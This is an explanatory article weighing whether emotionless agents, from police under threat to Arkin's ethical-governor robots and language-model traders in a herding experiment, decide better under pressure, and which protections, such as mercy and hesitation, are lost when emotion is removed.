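# Removing emotion from decision-making agents: which failures it prevents and which it introduces

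## What emotion does in a decision, and what it means to remove it

An emotionless agent is a decision-maker, usually a machine, built without fear, anger or a drive to protect itself. The usual argument for such agents starts from human failure. For example, a police officer who is afraid of being shot may fire too early, at a suspect who was about to surrender. An automatic air-defence system has no fear, but it may fire at a missile that exists only as a false track on its radar. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after errors of this general kind. Both mistakes can kill the wrong person, but fear plays a part only in the officer's. Whether removing emotion makes decisions safer depends on how common each kind of failure is, and on whether preventing one causes more of the other.

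*Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012) reproduced the officer's mistake in the laboratory. Thirty-six police officers faced video suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. To make the officers more anxious, the researchers sometimes switched on a cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at them. With the cannon on, the officers shot surrendering suspects more often and aimed less accurately. Their gaze did not change, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers were acting more on what they expected to see than on what was in front of them.

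A companion experiment, *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), had a suspect walk towards the officer with either a plastic knife or an electrical one. Officers pulled the trigger earlier when facing the electrical knife. The threat did not affect their timing when they only announced the shot, nor did it affect their estimates of distance. Fear seems to have changed the act of shooting but not what the officers saw. Plastic bullets are a milder threat than real ones, so these results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in real encounters.

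Threat, time shortage, repeated failure and high stakes are forms of pressure when they affect an agent while it decides.

### What emotions do

The psychologists Pfister and Böhm (2008) argued in *The multiplicity of emotions* that emotions do four jobs that decisions require: they supply information about what an option is worth, make fast choices possible, pick out what is relevant, and hold a person to a decision once it is made. They therefore considered it misleading to treat emotion as a fault in a process that would otherwise run well.

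Herbert Simon's account of emotion in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) starts from the fact that the mind can attend to only a few things at once. It therefore works through its goals in a queue, finishing one before starting the next. This is adequate in a mild environment but fails when a goal has a deadline, as when smoke comes under the door while somebody is finishing a letter. To survive, an organism also needs a process that keeps watch more or less continuously during the main work and can interrupt it to pursue other goals.

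Simon proposed that this interrupt mechanism has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion. It can be set off by loud or sudden events, anxious memories, and bodily needs. Hunger, for example, rises with the hours since the last meal, and past a certain threshold it interrupts whatever the person was doing.

The same account explains when emotion does harm. The interruption is usually useful because it triggers an inherited or learned response. But a stimulus that is both intense and persistent can keep interrupting and disrupt that response. For example, someone in a burning building might start for one door, panic again and start for another. Practice reduces the problem. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled rider does both at once with little sign of emotion. On Simon's theory, then, strong emotion occurs mostly in situations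 that are urgent, unexpected and unfamiliar, such as a gunfight.

This kind of interruption doesn't require feeling. Simon distinguished the interruption from the bodily arousal that often follows it, such as a racing heart, and from the feeling that accompanies the arousal. He based his theory on the interruption alone. Interrupts are routine in computing, so an engineer can give a machine this useful part of fear without the feeling, but can also forget to include it.

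Emotion directs attention as well as interrupting it. Any situation has indefinitely many features, and an agent that stopped to rule out each irrelevant one would never act. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued that emotions spare people this paralysis. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person afraid of a bear focuses on what matters for escape without stopping to decide what to ignore. Different emotions direct attention to different things. Pfister and Böhm point out that regret directs people to their own past choice and makes them want to undo it, while disappointment over the same loss makes them want to get away and blame their luck.

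Emotions also attach value to options. Liking and disliking put very different prospects on one scale, so a person can weigh them against each other. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that the brain marks options as good or bad according to the feelings they are likely to bring, drawing on evidence from patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients tend to make disadvantageous choices and can take a very long time to decide anything, even the date of a doctor's appointment. Damasio's explanation is disputed, but the patients' difficulties suggest that removing emotion does not necessarily make a person a calm and efficient reasoner.

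Emotion also prepares action. On one current theory, fear is a change in readiness that makes every way of escaping the danger more likely and every other action less likely. Anger does the same for attack. This fits the knife experiment, where threat affected the timing of officers' shots but not their judgement of distance. Speed alone does not require emotion, though, since strong chess players move fast by recognising patterns.

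Emotion's remaining jobs are social. The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, started from situations in which people do best by committing themselves to acts that will later look unattractive. Pfister and Böhm retell one of his examples with figures. A business owner could open a branch in another town but could not watch its manager. An honest manager would earn $1,000 and bring the owner $1,000. A cheating manager would take $1,500 and cost the owner $500. If the manager cares only about money, he will cheat. The owner can predict this, so the branch never opens and both get nothing. Suppose instead that cheating would make the manager feel guilt as bad as losing $10,000. Cheating would then leave him the equivalent of $8,500 worse off, so he would stay honest. His capacity for guilt earns him $1,000, provided that the owner can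 tell he has it and so opens the branch. Signals of emotion therefore matter to the theory. A blush may give away a lie, but Frank argues that people benefit from being known to blush.

Guilt makes promises more credible, and anger can do the same for threats. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe an online bargaining game over one dollar, in which one player proposed a split and the other could accept it or destroy the whole pot. The second player was in fact an actress, who sent a written demand and a short film of her face. When she demanded 70 per cent, an implausible threat, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. Her expression made no difference when she demanded half, a threat people readily believe anyway.

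An actress could produce the expression on request, which is slightly at odds with the claim that such signals are hard to fake. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's later book, raised a similar doubt, noting that many psychopaths appear trustworthy and that concern for reputation can keep people honest without guilt. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, went further and asked how much of the theory still holds once one rejects the game theory beneath it. The experiment supports the claim that expressions make threats more believable, but it does not establish that emotions evolved for that purpose.

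An agent can also make commitments without emotion. A general can burn the bridges behind his army, and a merchant can sign a contract that penalizes default. A machine that cannot depart from its program is committed about as firmly as anything can be, if the other side knows the program. Most of the other functions above can also be performed without emotion, so removing an emotion leaves its function unfilled only if the designer has not replaced it.

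### What "emotionless" can mean

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a common textbook definition gives an emotion three components: changes in the body, a behavioural response, and a conscious feeling. An agent might lack one of these and keep the others, so "emotionless" is ambiguous. In arguments about machines and soldiers, it can mean that the agent feels nothing, that it has no drive to preserve itself, that arousal does not impair its performance, or that it has no guilt, pity or dread to restrain it. People often treat these meanings as if each implied the others, but an agent can be emotionless in one sense and not in another.

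Most theorists regard feeling as distinct from emotion and not strictly necessary for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, though a few influential researchers identify the two. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler (2018) proposed studying emotions by their causes and effects and setting conscious experience aside for the time being. On that approach, a robot could in principle have emotions. A functional emotion is an internal state that shapes a system's behaviour as an emotion would shape a person's, whether or not the system feels anything. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have described such states in its language model Claude but found no evidence of feeling, according to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* A machine that feels nothing may therefore still have emotions in a sense that matters.

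Self-preservation can also exist without feeling. A robot vacuum cleaner stops working and returns to its dock when its battery runs low. This works like Simon's hunger threshold, and the robot presumably feels nothing. Conversely, a soldier who no longer cares whether he lives can still be full of rage.

People can learn to stay steady under arousal. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, tested 27 police officers in a shooting exercise against an opponent who sometimes shot back with coloured soap cartridges. At first the return fire made everyone less accurate. After one group had practised under fire, its accuracy no longer fell when the opponent shot back. The officers kept their instinct for survival and their capacity for pity. The training removed one bad effect of fear, which is a large part of what people hope to avoid by using a machine.

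An agent can just as easily lack guilt, pity or dread and still have other emotions. A swindler may feel no guilt and still be terrified of prison. The same machine can have no life to protect and never panic, which is much of the case for emotionless agents, and also have no pity, which is much of the case against them.

### The agents in question

Claims about "machines" in this debate fail to distinguish between systems that work quite differently. Fixed-rule automation takes the action its programmers specified when a given condition holds. Examples are a thermostat and an order to sell a share once its price falls below a set level. Such a system has no feelings, and it interrupts its work only for events that somebody anticipated.

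A trained classifier sorts things into categories using a rule learned from examples instead of one written by a programmer. Spam filters work this way, as does software that looks for a face in a crowd or a tumour in a scan. Because nobody wrote the rule down, it is harder to predict where the classifier will go wrong.

Language-model agents are newer. Each is built around a model trained on an enormous quantity of human writing. Given a task such as repairing a program or arranging a trip, an agent can plan the steps, use other software, check the result and try again. Because people wrote the training text, a good deal of it while frightened or angry, it is much less obvious that these agents lack anything like emotion than that a thermostat does.

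The last kind of agent combines people with any of these, such as a radiologist reading scans alongside a classifier or a crew at an air-defence console. In practice this is often the agent that matters. The people in it still have emotions, so using an emotionless machine does not by itself remove emotion from the decision.

### Kinds of error

A comparison of these agents should cover the kinds of errors they make as well as how often they make them. *Idiosyncratic error*, or noise, varies from one decision-maker or occasion to the next. A teacher who gives the same essay a B on Monday and a C on Friday is noisy. *Systematic error*, or bias, recurs in the same direction whenever the same kind of case comes up. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has this kind of error, and weighing oneself again does not correct it.

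Frightened people can be biased, just as machines can. The officers under fire in *Shoot or don't shoot?* erred consistently towards shooting rather than at random.

*Correlated error* occurs when several agents go wrong on the same case, or at the same time, more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. If ten friends rely on one weather app and it fails to forecast rain, they may all get wet on the same afternoon. This can happen even if the app is unbiased and forecasts too much rain as often as too little.

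A *specification error* is a fault in the rules, goal, data or assumptions that people give a system, which the system then follows faithfully. If a recipe lists a tablespoon of salt where it should list a teaspoon, a cook who measures carelessly may happen to save the soup, but one who follows the recipe carefully will ruin it, however calm they are.

The usual safeguard against all of these is *supervisory control*, in which the machine acts and a person watches and may intervene, as an attendant does at a row of self-service tills. Its typical weakness is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, as when a writer lets a spell-checker change a correctly spelled surname.

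## The case that agents without emotion behave better under pressure

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued that armed robots could one day treat civilians better than soldiers do. He turned to machines because he had studied how soldiers behave in war and had little hope of reforming them. Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, wrote that he was against killing in all its forms and hoped that nobody would ever need such machines.

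### Arkin's argument

Arkin's first reason was that a robot need not protect itself. A commander can sacrifice it if necessary, and it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, whereas a soldier who waits in that situation may die.

An agent with less to lose can wait for more certainty before it shoots. Let *p* be the probability that a figure in a doorway is an armed enemy, *A* the harm of shooting an innocent person, and *B* the harm of failing to shoot an enemy. Shooting has the lower expected harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, or when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). For a soldier who values his own life as much as a stranger's, *A* equals *B*, so he should shoot once he is more than 50 per cent sure. If losing a robot is a twentieth as bad as losing a life, the robot should wait until it is about 95 per cent sure.

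The advantage shrinks when somebody else is in danger. If the enemy in the doorway would kill a soldier standing next to the robot, *B* is a human life again and the threshold drops back to 50 per cent. This situation is likely to be common, since Arkin wants robots to fight alongside soldiers instead of replacing them.

When only the robot is at risk, it can accept delays that a person cannot. *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training*, a study of police cadets, describes an experiment in which suspects held a gun pointed at the ground. The suspects took 360 milliseconds on average to raise the gun and fire, while officers who were already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to shoot back. An officer who waits for the gun to move will often be too late.

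Arkin's laboratory tried to build the robot's patience into software. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe an "ethical governor", a component that sits between the robot's choice to fire and the weapon itself. The governor lets the robot fire only if all of the following hold:

- The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
- No prohibition applies, such as the ban on attacking targets close to a cultural landmark.
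- The rules of engagement require force in this situation.
- Some combination of weapon and aim keeps the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the military value of the target.

Otherwise the robot holds fire. If it is not certain enough, it can move to get a better look. If the target has surrendered, the robot calls friendly forces to take a prisoner.

This argument depends on the first condition, reliable target identification. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that such reliability was beyond the state of the art in most situations, although they expected machines to identify targets better than people eventually. A robot that is confident but wrong about a target will pass the check, and its lack of fear will not prevent the error.

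Robots can also operate without anger. Arkin lists revenge for lost comrades among the causes of war crimes, a motive that a robot without anger would lack. He also thinks that robots need not fall into scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to the story they expect and discard whatever contradicts it. His example is the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

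His remaining reasons have less to do with emotion. Robots may carry better sensors and combine more information before firing, but better equipment would help a frightened soldier too. A robot in a mixed unit could also report violations by either side, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

Arkin expects robots to be more ethical than human soldiers, but not perfectly ethical. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) argues that autonomous weapons are acceptable if they cause fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers would, and that governments should ban them if they cannot. He supports a moratorium until the question is settled. Settling it requires comparing casualty rates on similar missions, because a single civilian death caused by a robot or a soldier is not enough to decide the case. Arkin had no such rate for robots, so his evidence is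 nearly all about people.

### The 2006 troop survey

Much of that evidence comes from a survey of American troops in Iraq, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). It was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics, and 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered anonymously. According to Arkin, about 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, defined as damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report this as troops with low levels. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

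These are self-reports, and soldiers may leave things out even when they are anonymous. The link with anger is only a correlation. Troops who had seen heavy combat were also nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment, and heavy combat could plausibly both make people angry and give them more occasions to do harm.

Even if anger caused the whole difference, removing it might leave most of the mistreatment in place. If a quarter of the troops were very angry and offended at twice the rate of the rest, an overall rate of 10 per cent would mean 16 per cent among the angry and 8 per cent among the others. Bringing the angry troops down to the others' rate would cut the overall rate to 8 per cent. If half of the troops were very angry, it would fall to about 7 per cent. The true effect could be larger, since the calmer troops presumably felt some anger too.

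The survey's mistreatment figure also does not cover decisions to kill, which are the subject of Arkin's argument. A robot would probably do well on a question about kicking, because it has no reason to kick anyone, but that would not show that it makes better decisions about killing.

Several of the other findings are about leadership, and a robot would take its orders from the same officers. About a third of the marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that troops must not mistreat noncombatants. Around three in ten had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite their training. Just under 10 per cent said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

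Arkin's own list of explanations for war crimes includes revenge and frustration, but also unclear orders, rapid turnover of commanders, an enemy who is hard to define and pressure to produce a high body count. The last four could lead even a calm agent astray. He adds that people sometimes kill civilians deliberately, to punish a population or because it helps them win, and he considers such thinking alien to artificial intelligence. He may be right about the robot, but a commander usually does this thinking, and a robot without anger could carry out the plan unless it was forbidden by its governor's rules, which the commander's own side would write.

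The survey describes troops fighting an insurgency among civilians, but Arkin recommends keeping autonomous weapons out of counterinsurgencies and using them in high-intensity wars between states, on narrow missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers. The strongest evidence of human misconduct therefore comes from the kind of war in which he would not use these weapons.

Machines are one possible remedy, and ethics training is another. After the survey, the Army added more battlefield ethics to its training for junior leaders, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

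### Police officers under threat

An experiment can separate an emotion from the situations that provoke it more easily than a survey can, because experimenters can turn the threat on and off. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans did this with a plastic-bullet cannon.

According to *The Anxiety Bias*, Tactical Science's summary of the experiment, the officers had about 15 years of service on average. Each went through 48 trials with the cannon off and 48 with it on, and it hit each officer five to seven times over the session. Officers shot about 12 per cent of surrendering suspects with the cannon off and about 18 per cent with it on. They still shot the armed suspects with the cannon on, and did so slightly faster, in 467 milliseconds instead of 493.

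This is good evidence for Arkin's claim about fear, but it also limits the claim. Experienced officers wrongly shot about one in eight surrendering suspects even when nothing was firing at them, so roughly two thirds of the wrong shootings under threat would probably have happened without the cannon. In both conditions, the wrong shots came about 100 milliseconds sooner than the correct ones, so the officers seem to have fired before they could have seen whether there was a gun. A machine could make the same mistake if its designers set it to react that early.

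These officers were less anxious by temperament than the general population, so fear may well affect other officers more. But the experiment compared frightened people with calmer people and did not test any machines.

An earlier pilot study with seven officers, *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), suggests how self-preservation interferes with shooting accuracy. When an opponent sometimes shot back with soap cartridges, the officers moved faster, crouched and blinked more, and their accuracy fell. Crouching makes sense for someone who might be hit, but an expendable robot would have no need to do it.

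However, fear does not always make people worse at telling whom to shoot. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel made shooting decisions under the threat of an electric shock. They responded faster and with less confidence, but they distinguished friends from foes as well as they did without the threat. Unclear images, which a robot's camera can also produce, had a greater effect. They made participants readier to shoot, so they hit more enemies but also more friends.

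People can also hold fire when frightened. The cadet study mentioned above cites research on Norwegian officers, who tended to wait in real confrontations until a threat turned into an actual attack, sometimes at avoidable risk to themselves. This is much the restraint that Arkin wants from robots, and the officers showed it while their own lives were at risk. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans found that practice under fire also helps. The right comparison for a robot is therefore a well-trained officer, which is a higher standard than a frightened novice.

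### Losing money on a coin toss

Traders can sometimes calculate the right choice, and Shiv and colleagues (2005) used a game in which this was easy. In each of 20 rounds, a player could keep $1 or bet it on a coin toss. A player who lost the toss lost the dollar, and one who won received $2.50. Betting therefore returned $1.25 on average, half of $2.50, compared with $1 for keeping the money, regardless of earlier tosses.

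A player who staked a dollar on each of the 20 tosses would end with $25 on average, while one who never staked would keep $20. Staking every time leaves a player with less than $20 only if seven or fewer tosses win, which has a probability of about 13 per cent. Yet healthy players grew cautious after losses. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion did not, so they played better.

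The result depends on the prize. If a win paid $1.50, each bet would return only 75 cents on average, and a player scared off by losses would save money. Losses on a fair coin also don't help predict the next toss, whereas a run of losses in a real market may mean that the trader's strategy is bad. The patients' indifference to losses helped them because betting had the higher average return in every round.

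Lo, Repin and Steenbarger (2005) followed independent day traders through a training programme. Those who reacted more intensely to their gains and losses tended to perform worse. This fits the view that strong emotion harms trading, though losing money also upsets people, so poor performance may have caused some of the emotion. The study could also only compare intense emotion with milder emotion, because no traders without emotion were available.

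### Language models in a herding experiment

Language models allow a more direct comparison. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeats an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, but replaces the 32 finance professionals from London with language models. The experiment tests for herding, which is ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. Economists often blame herding for price bubbles.

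In the game, an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70 per cent of the time. Traders act one at a time and can see all earlier trades. A computerised market maker adjusts the price after each trade. Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all four. They called a decision "rational" if the trader would buy on white and sell on blue.

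In the first of two main versions, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the second, the market maker thinks the asset's value has probably not changed, and so moves the price too slowly. Traders with a signal know the value has changed, so they can profit by following the crowd.

| Share of decisions (%) | Professionals, version 1 | Models, version 1 | Professionals, version 2 | Models, version 2 |
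|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white, sell on blue ("rational") | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follow one signal, sit out on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| No trade whatever the signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

On average, the models did better than the professionals in both versions, but their results in the first varied widely. Llama 3 was rational in 98 per cent of its decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71 per cent. Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 were rational in only 38 and 37 per cent, which is worse than the professionals, although they mostly erred by abstaining on one of the signals.

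The professionals did not herd much either. In a redraft of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimated that people followed the crowd against their own interest in about 5 per cent of decisions in the first version and 2 per cent in the second. A calmer agent could therefore have reduced herding only slightly. The experiment did not measure emotion, so its results do not show whether the professionals' other mistakes came from nerves or from difficult arithmetic.

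In the second version, the models' 97 per cent is less impressive than it looks. In one round, the earlier traders had made four purchases, one sale and one pass, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 left the other traders out of its calculation. It reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue.

For a trader who knows that the value has changed, each earlier purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same number. Four purchases and one sale turn even odds into about 11.5 to 1. A blue signal is bad news and multiplies those odds by 3/7, but that still leaves about 5 to 1, which makes the asset worth about 83. At a price of 62, the trader should have bought on either signal.

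In this version, following the crowd was the most profitable choice in about 37 per cent of the models' decisions, but they never did it. The professionals missed most of their chances too, but they took some. The models' neglect of other traders also explains most of their stranger choices in the first version. For example, one agent with a blue signal bought at about 16 because it thought the asset was worth 30, even though the last four trades had been sales.

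Hansen and Lee then told the models when following the crowd would be profitable. In the second version, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions, while herding was the best choice in 82 per cent. The average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the game's currency. Nova Pro still never herded. An agent without fear or greed can therefore herd if its owner asks for profit, as most owners of a trading system would. When Hansen and Lee simulated longer markets, agents with these instructions usually brought the price to its true value quickly, but in a few runs an early wrong signal set off a cascade and the price stayed far from that value.

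Two variations come close to a test of pressure. Hansen and Lee told the models in one run that each unit of the game's currency was worth a million pounds, and in another that it was worth nothing. The models behaved much the same in both. In the first version, 52 per cent of decisions were rational at the high stakes and 51 per cent at zero. Telling the models to act like a typical human, partly driven by greed and fear, did not make them less rational either. These results are consistent with steadiness under pressure, but no model stood to gain or lose anything, and the instructions may have had little effect on how the models handled a short arithmetic problem.

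Reversing the colours had a much larger effect. With green for good news and red for bad, the models performed about as before. When Hansen and Lee switched the colours, so that red meant good news, and explained this in the instructions, the share of rational decisions fell from about 99 to 51 per cent. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, buying on bad news and selling on good. Llama 3 often bought or sold regardless of its signal. Claude 3.7, the only one of the four that worked through problems at length before answering, was almost unaffected. Hansen and Lee suggest that the problem may fade as models improve.

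People were not tested with the reversed colours, and they might also have struggled. Even so, the result counts against part of Arkin's argument. Claude 3.5 fitted new information to its existing expectation that green is good, even though the instructions plainly stated otherwise. This resembles scenario fulfilment, but it happened without stress. Removing fear does not remove expectations, because a trained system gets those from its data.

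Liu's discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* raised further doubts about how far the results apply to real markets. Nearly all the information an AI trader can get is public, so it is unclear what its private signal would be. The human results date from before 2009, and traders may have changed since. Finance professionals also help train these models and may have taught them not to herd, in which case the models' restraint would come from training rather than calm reasoning.

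### A robot with guilt

Arkin ultimately did not want to remove all emotion from the machine. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a military robot with a variable called guilt. The robot also has a governor, which checks a shot before the robot takes it, while the adaptor changes the robot's behaviour after something has gone wrong.

Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* explains that the adaptor uses Smits and De Boeck's mathematical model of human guilt and is triggered by unexpectedly heavy battle damage. The robot estimates how much destruction a weapon will cause, fires, and compares the estimate with the actual damage. If the damage exceeds the estimate, guilt rises. *Robotic Guilt*, Barker's summary of a New York Times report, says the robot stops using that weapon once guilt reaches a set threshold. For example, if the robot expects a missile to destroy one building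 and it destroys three, its guilt rises, perhaps by enough to rule out the missile for later targets.

Arkin and Ulam's guilt adaptor is a functional emotion, since it plays part of the role that guilt plays in a person. Arkin chose guilt because psychologists have found that it can lead people to change their behaviour for the better, and he hoped to add compassion and empathy later. He wanted to leave out fear and anger, which he thought made soldiers dangerous, but not emotions that might act as a restraint. He and Ulam demonstrated the adaptor only in simulation.

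Under this rule, guilt depends more on whether the damage exceeds the robot's prediction than on how much harm the strike does. If the robot predicts that a strike will kill ten civilians, the governor accepts this as proportionate, and ten civilians die, guilt does not rise. A soldier who gave the same order might feel guilty for years. The rule also relies on the robot's own count of the damage, so guilt will not rise if the robot mistakes civilians for combatants before it fires and makes the same mistake when it counts the dead.

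## The case that emotion prevents harm

Arkin and Ulam's robot would feel no guilt about ten civilian deaths that it had correctly predicted. Critics of autonomous weapons think an agent needs guilt in this situation. Pity, guilt, dread or disgust sometimes makes people refuse to carry out an order or plan that looks correct on paper, whereas an agent without these emotions would carry it out.

In the best-known example, from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a child points a gun at a robot and the robot shoots. The shooting may well be lawful. A human soldier might think of his own children, hold fire, and try to capture the child or take another route, in which case compassion would save someone the law does not protect.

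The example is weaker than it looks, because the child threatens only a machine, and by Arkin's argument a machine can take the risk of holding fire. If the child were aiming at a soldier instead, pity might be the only thing that could keep the child from being shot, but the soldier could then be killed.

Human Rights Watch also worries about rulers who order troops to fire on their own people. Even hardened soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, but robots would not. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him and the troops went in anyway, so his refusal did not prevent the killing. Such refusals restrain a ruler mainly when enough people refuse.

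Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the argument to policing, where UN standards require officers to show restraint and to kill only as a last resort. Human Rights Watch accepts that a machine would not shoot out of fear or anger, but adds that the machine would also lack people's natural reluctance to hurt one another. The two sides therefore largely agree about which emotions a robot would lack, but disagree about which matter more. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Arkin has casualty rates for robots to settle the question.

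Some objections do not depend on casualties. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that "machines lack morality and mortality" and should therefore have no power over life and death. He wanted a human to decide and to take responsibility for each life lost. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that soldiers owe even their enemies a kind of respect, which includes recognising them as people when deciding to kill them, and that nobody does this if a robot picks the target. He concedes that the argument is weaker if the robot is merely a tool of whoever sent it, and that robots might identify targets reliably where civilians are scarce, as in fights between submarines.

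These objections would apply even to a robot that never hit a civilian, so they do not show that emotion prevents harm. To argue that it does, critics can point to four protections: mercy, which leads some people to refuse unlawful orders; hesitation when something feels wrong; fear of punishment; and visible distress, which can warn others.

### Mercy and the refusal of orders

On 16 March 1968, American infantry killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air. He landed between a group of soldiers and some villagers hiding in a bunker, and told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if the Americans fired on the villagers. He persuaded other pilots to fly the villagers out. His crew later pulled a living child from a ditch full of bodies, and Thompson, who had a son of about the same age, flew the child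 to a hospital.

Thompson resembles the soldier in Human Rights Watch's example, but the law supported what he did. A robot with a reliable rule against shooting unarmed people would also have refused to take part. Sparrow doubts that rules can replace feeling here. He argues that murder is a great evil because of its place in a network of moral and emotional responses, which a definition does not capture. He may be right, but a machine can hold fire without understanding why murder is evil.

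It is harder to imagine a machine doing the rest of what Thompson did. He left his assigned task, protected strangers and threatened his own side. Few armies would want a robot that would point its guns at their own troops, even if they could in principle build one.

Mercy of this kind was also rare at My Lai. Several infantrymen refused to shoot, but none of them stopped the others. Pity did not prevent another soldier, Paul Meadlo, from killing. He wept while he fired, according to testimony at the court martial.

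Human Rights Watch suggests that such feelings are usually stronger. It quotes Dave Grossman, a retired Army Ranger, who believes that most men resist killing so intensely that many soldiers will die before they overcome this resistance. Grossman's book *On Killing* relies heavily on the work of S.L.A. Marshall, an American army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall claimed that on average only about 15 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in a given action, and no more than 25 per cent in the best companies. He said he learned this from group interviews with some 400 companies soon after they had fought.

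Historians have found little to support these figures. Roger Spiller (1988), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no such statistics. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to many interviews did not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian officers filled in during the same war and found that they were generally satisfied with their men's firing, though some complained that the men fired too much.

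Even an accurate count would not show that the men who held fire were merciful. A soldier may not shoot because he is afraid or cannot see a target. Marshall regarded the low rate as a defect, and he later reported that more than half of the infantry fired in Korea, after the army had changed its training. If soldiers do have a strong resistance to killing, training can apparently remove much of it.

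### Hesitation when something feels wrong

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The system rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

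Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". He also gave reasons for doubting the alarm: he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and flawed, and ground radar did not confirm the launches.

Those reasons could have been enough without the feeling. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 10,000, that one attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, and that the system produced a false alarm of this kind on one night in 1,000. A warning of five missiles would then be 1,000 times as likely to be false as real. A computer with these figures would have reached Petrov's conclusion, but not if it had been instructed to pass on every warning that the satellites rated as reliable.

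Petrov's gut feeling may still have mattered, perhaps by making him stop and look for reasons, which would fit Simon's idea of emotion as an interruption. The feeling may also have come from his expertise with the system rather than from fear. The main evidence is his own recollections, given years later, which cannot separate these possibilities. It is also uncertain what his report prevented, since others would have had to decide on a counterattack.

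According to Damasio's somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis, feelings mark options as good or bad. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with sweating or a faster pulse. The brain links that reaction to the kind of option that led to it, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, is important for forming the link. When the person later considers a similar option, this region brings back the bodily reaction or a trace of it in the brain. This turns the person against the option, perhaps before he can say why.

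Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) tested patients with damage to this region on what became known as the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a fine. Players are not told the pattern, which is as follows:

| Deck | Pay per card | Fines in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
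|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B, although their intelligence and memory were largely intact.

In a second study, Bechara and colleagues (1997) measured how much players' palms sweated. Healthy players began to sweat before drawing from the bad decks, and started avoiding those decks, while they still could not explain what was wrong with them. The patients did not sweat in advance. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them. Damasio's group took this as evidence that knowing the better option is not always enough and that feeling helps people act on that knowledge.

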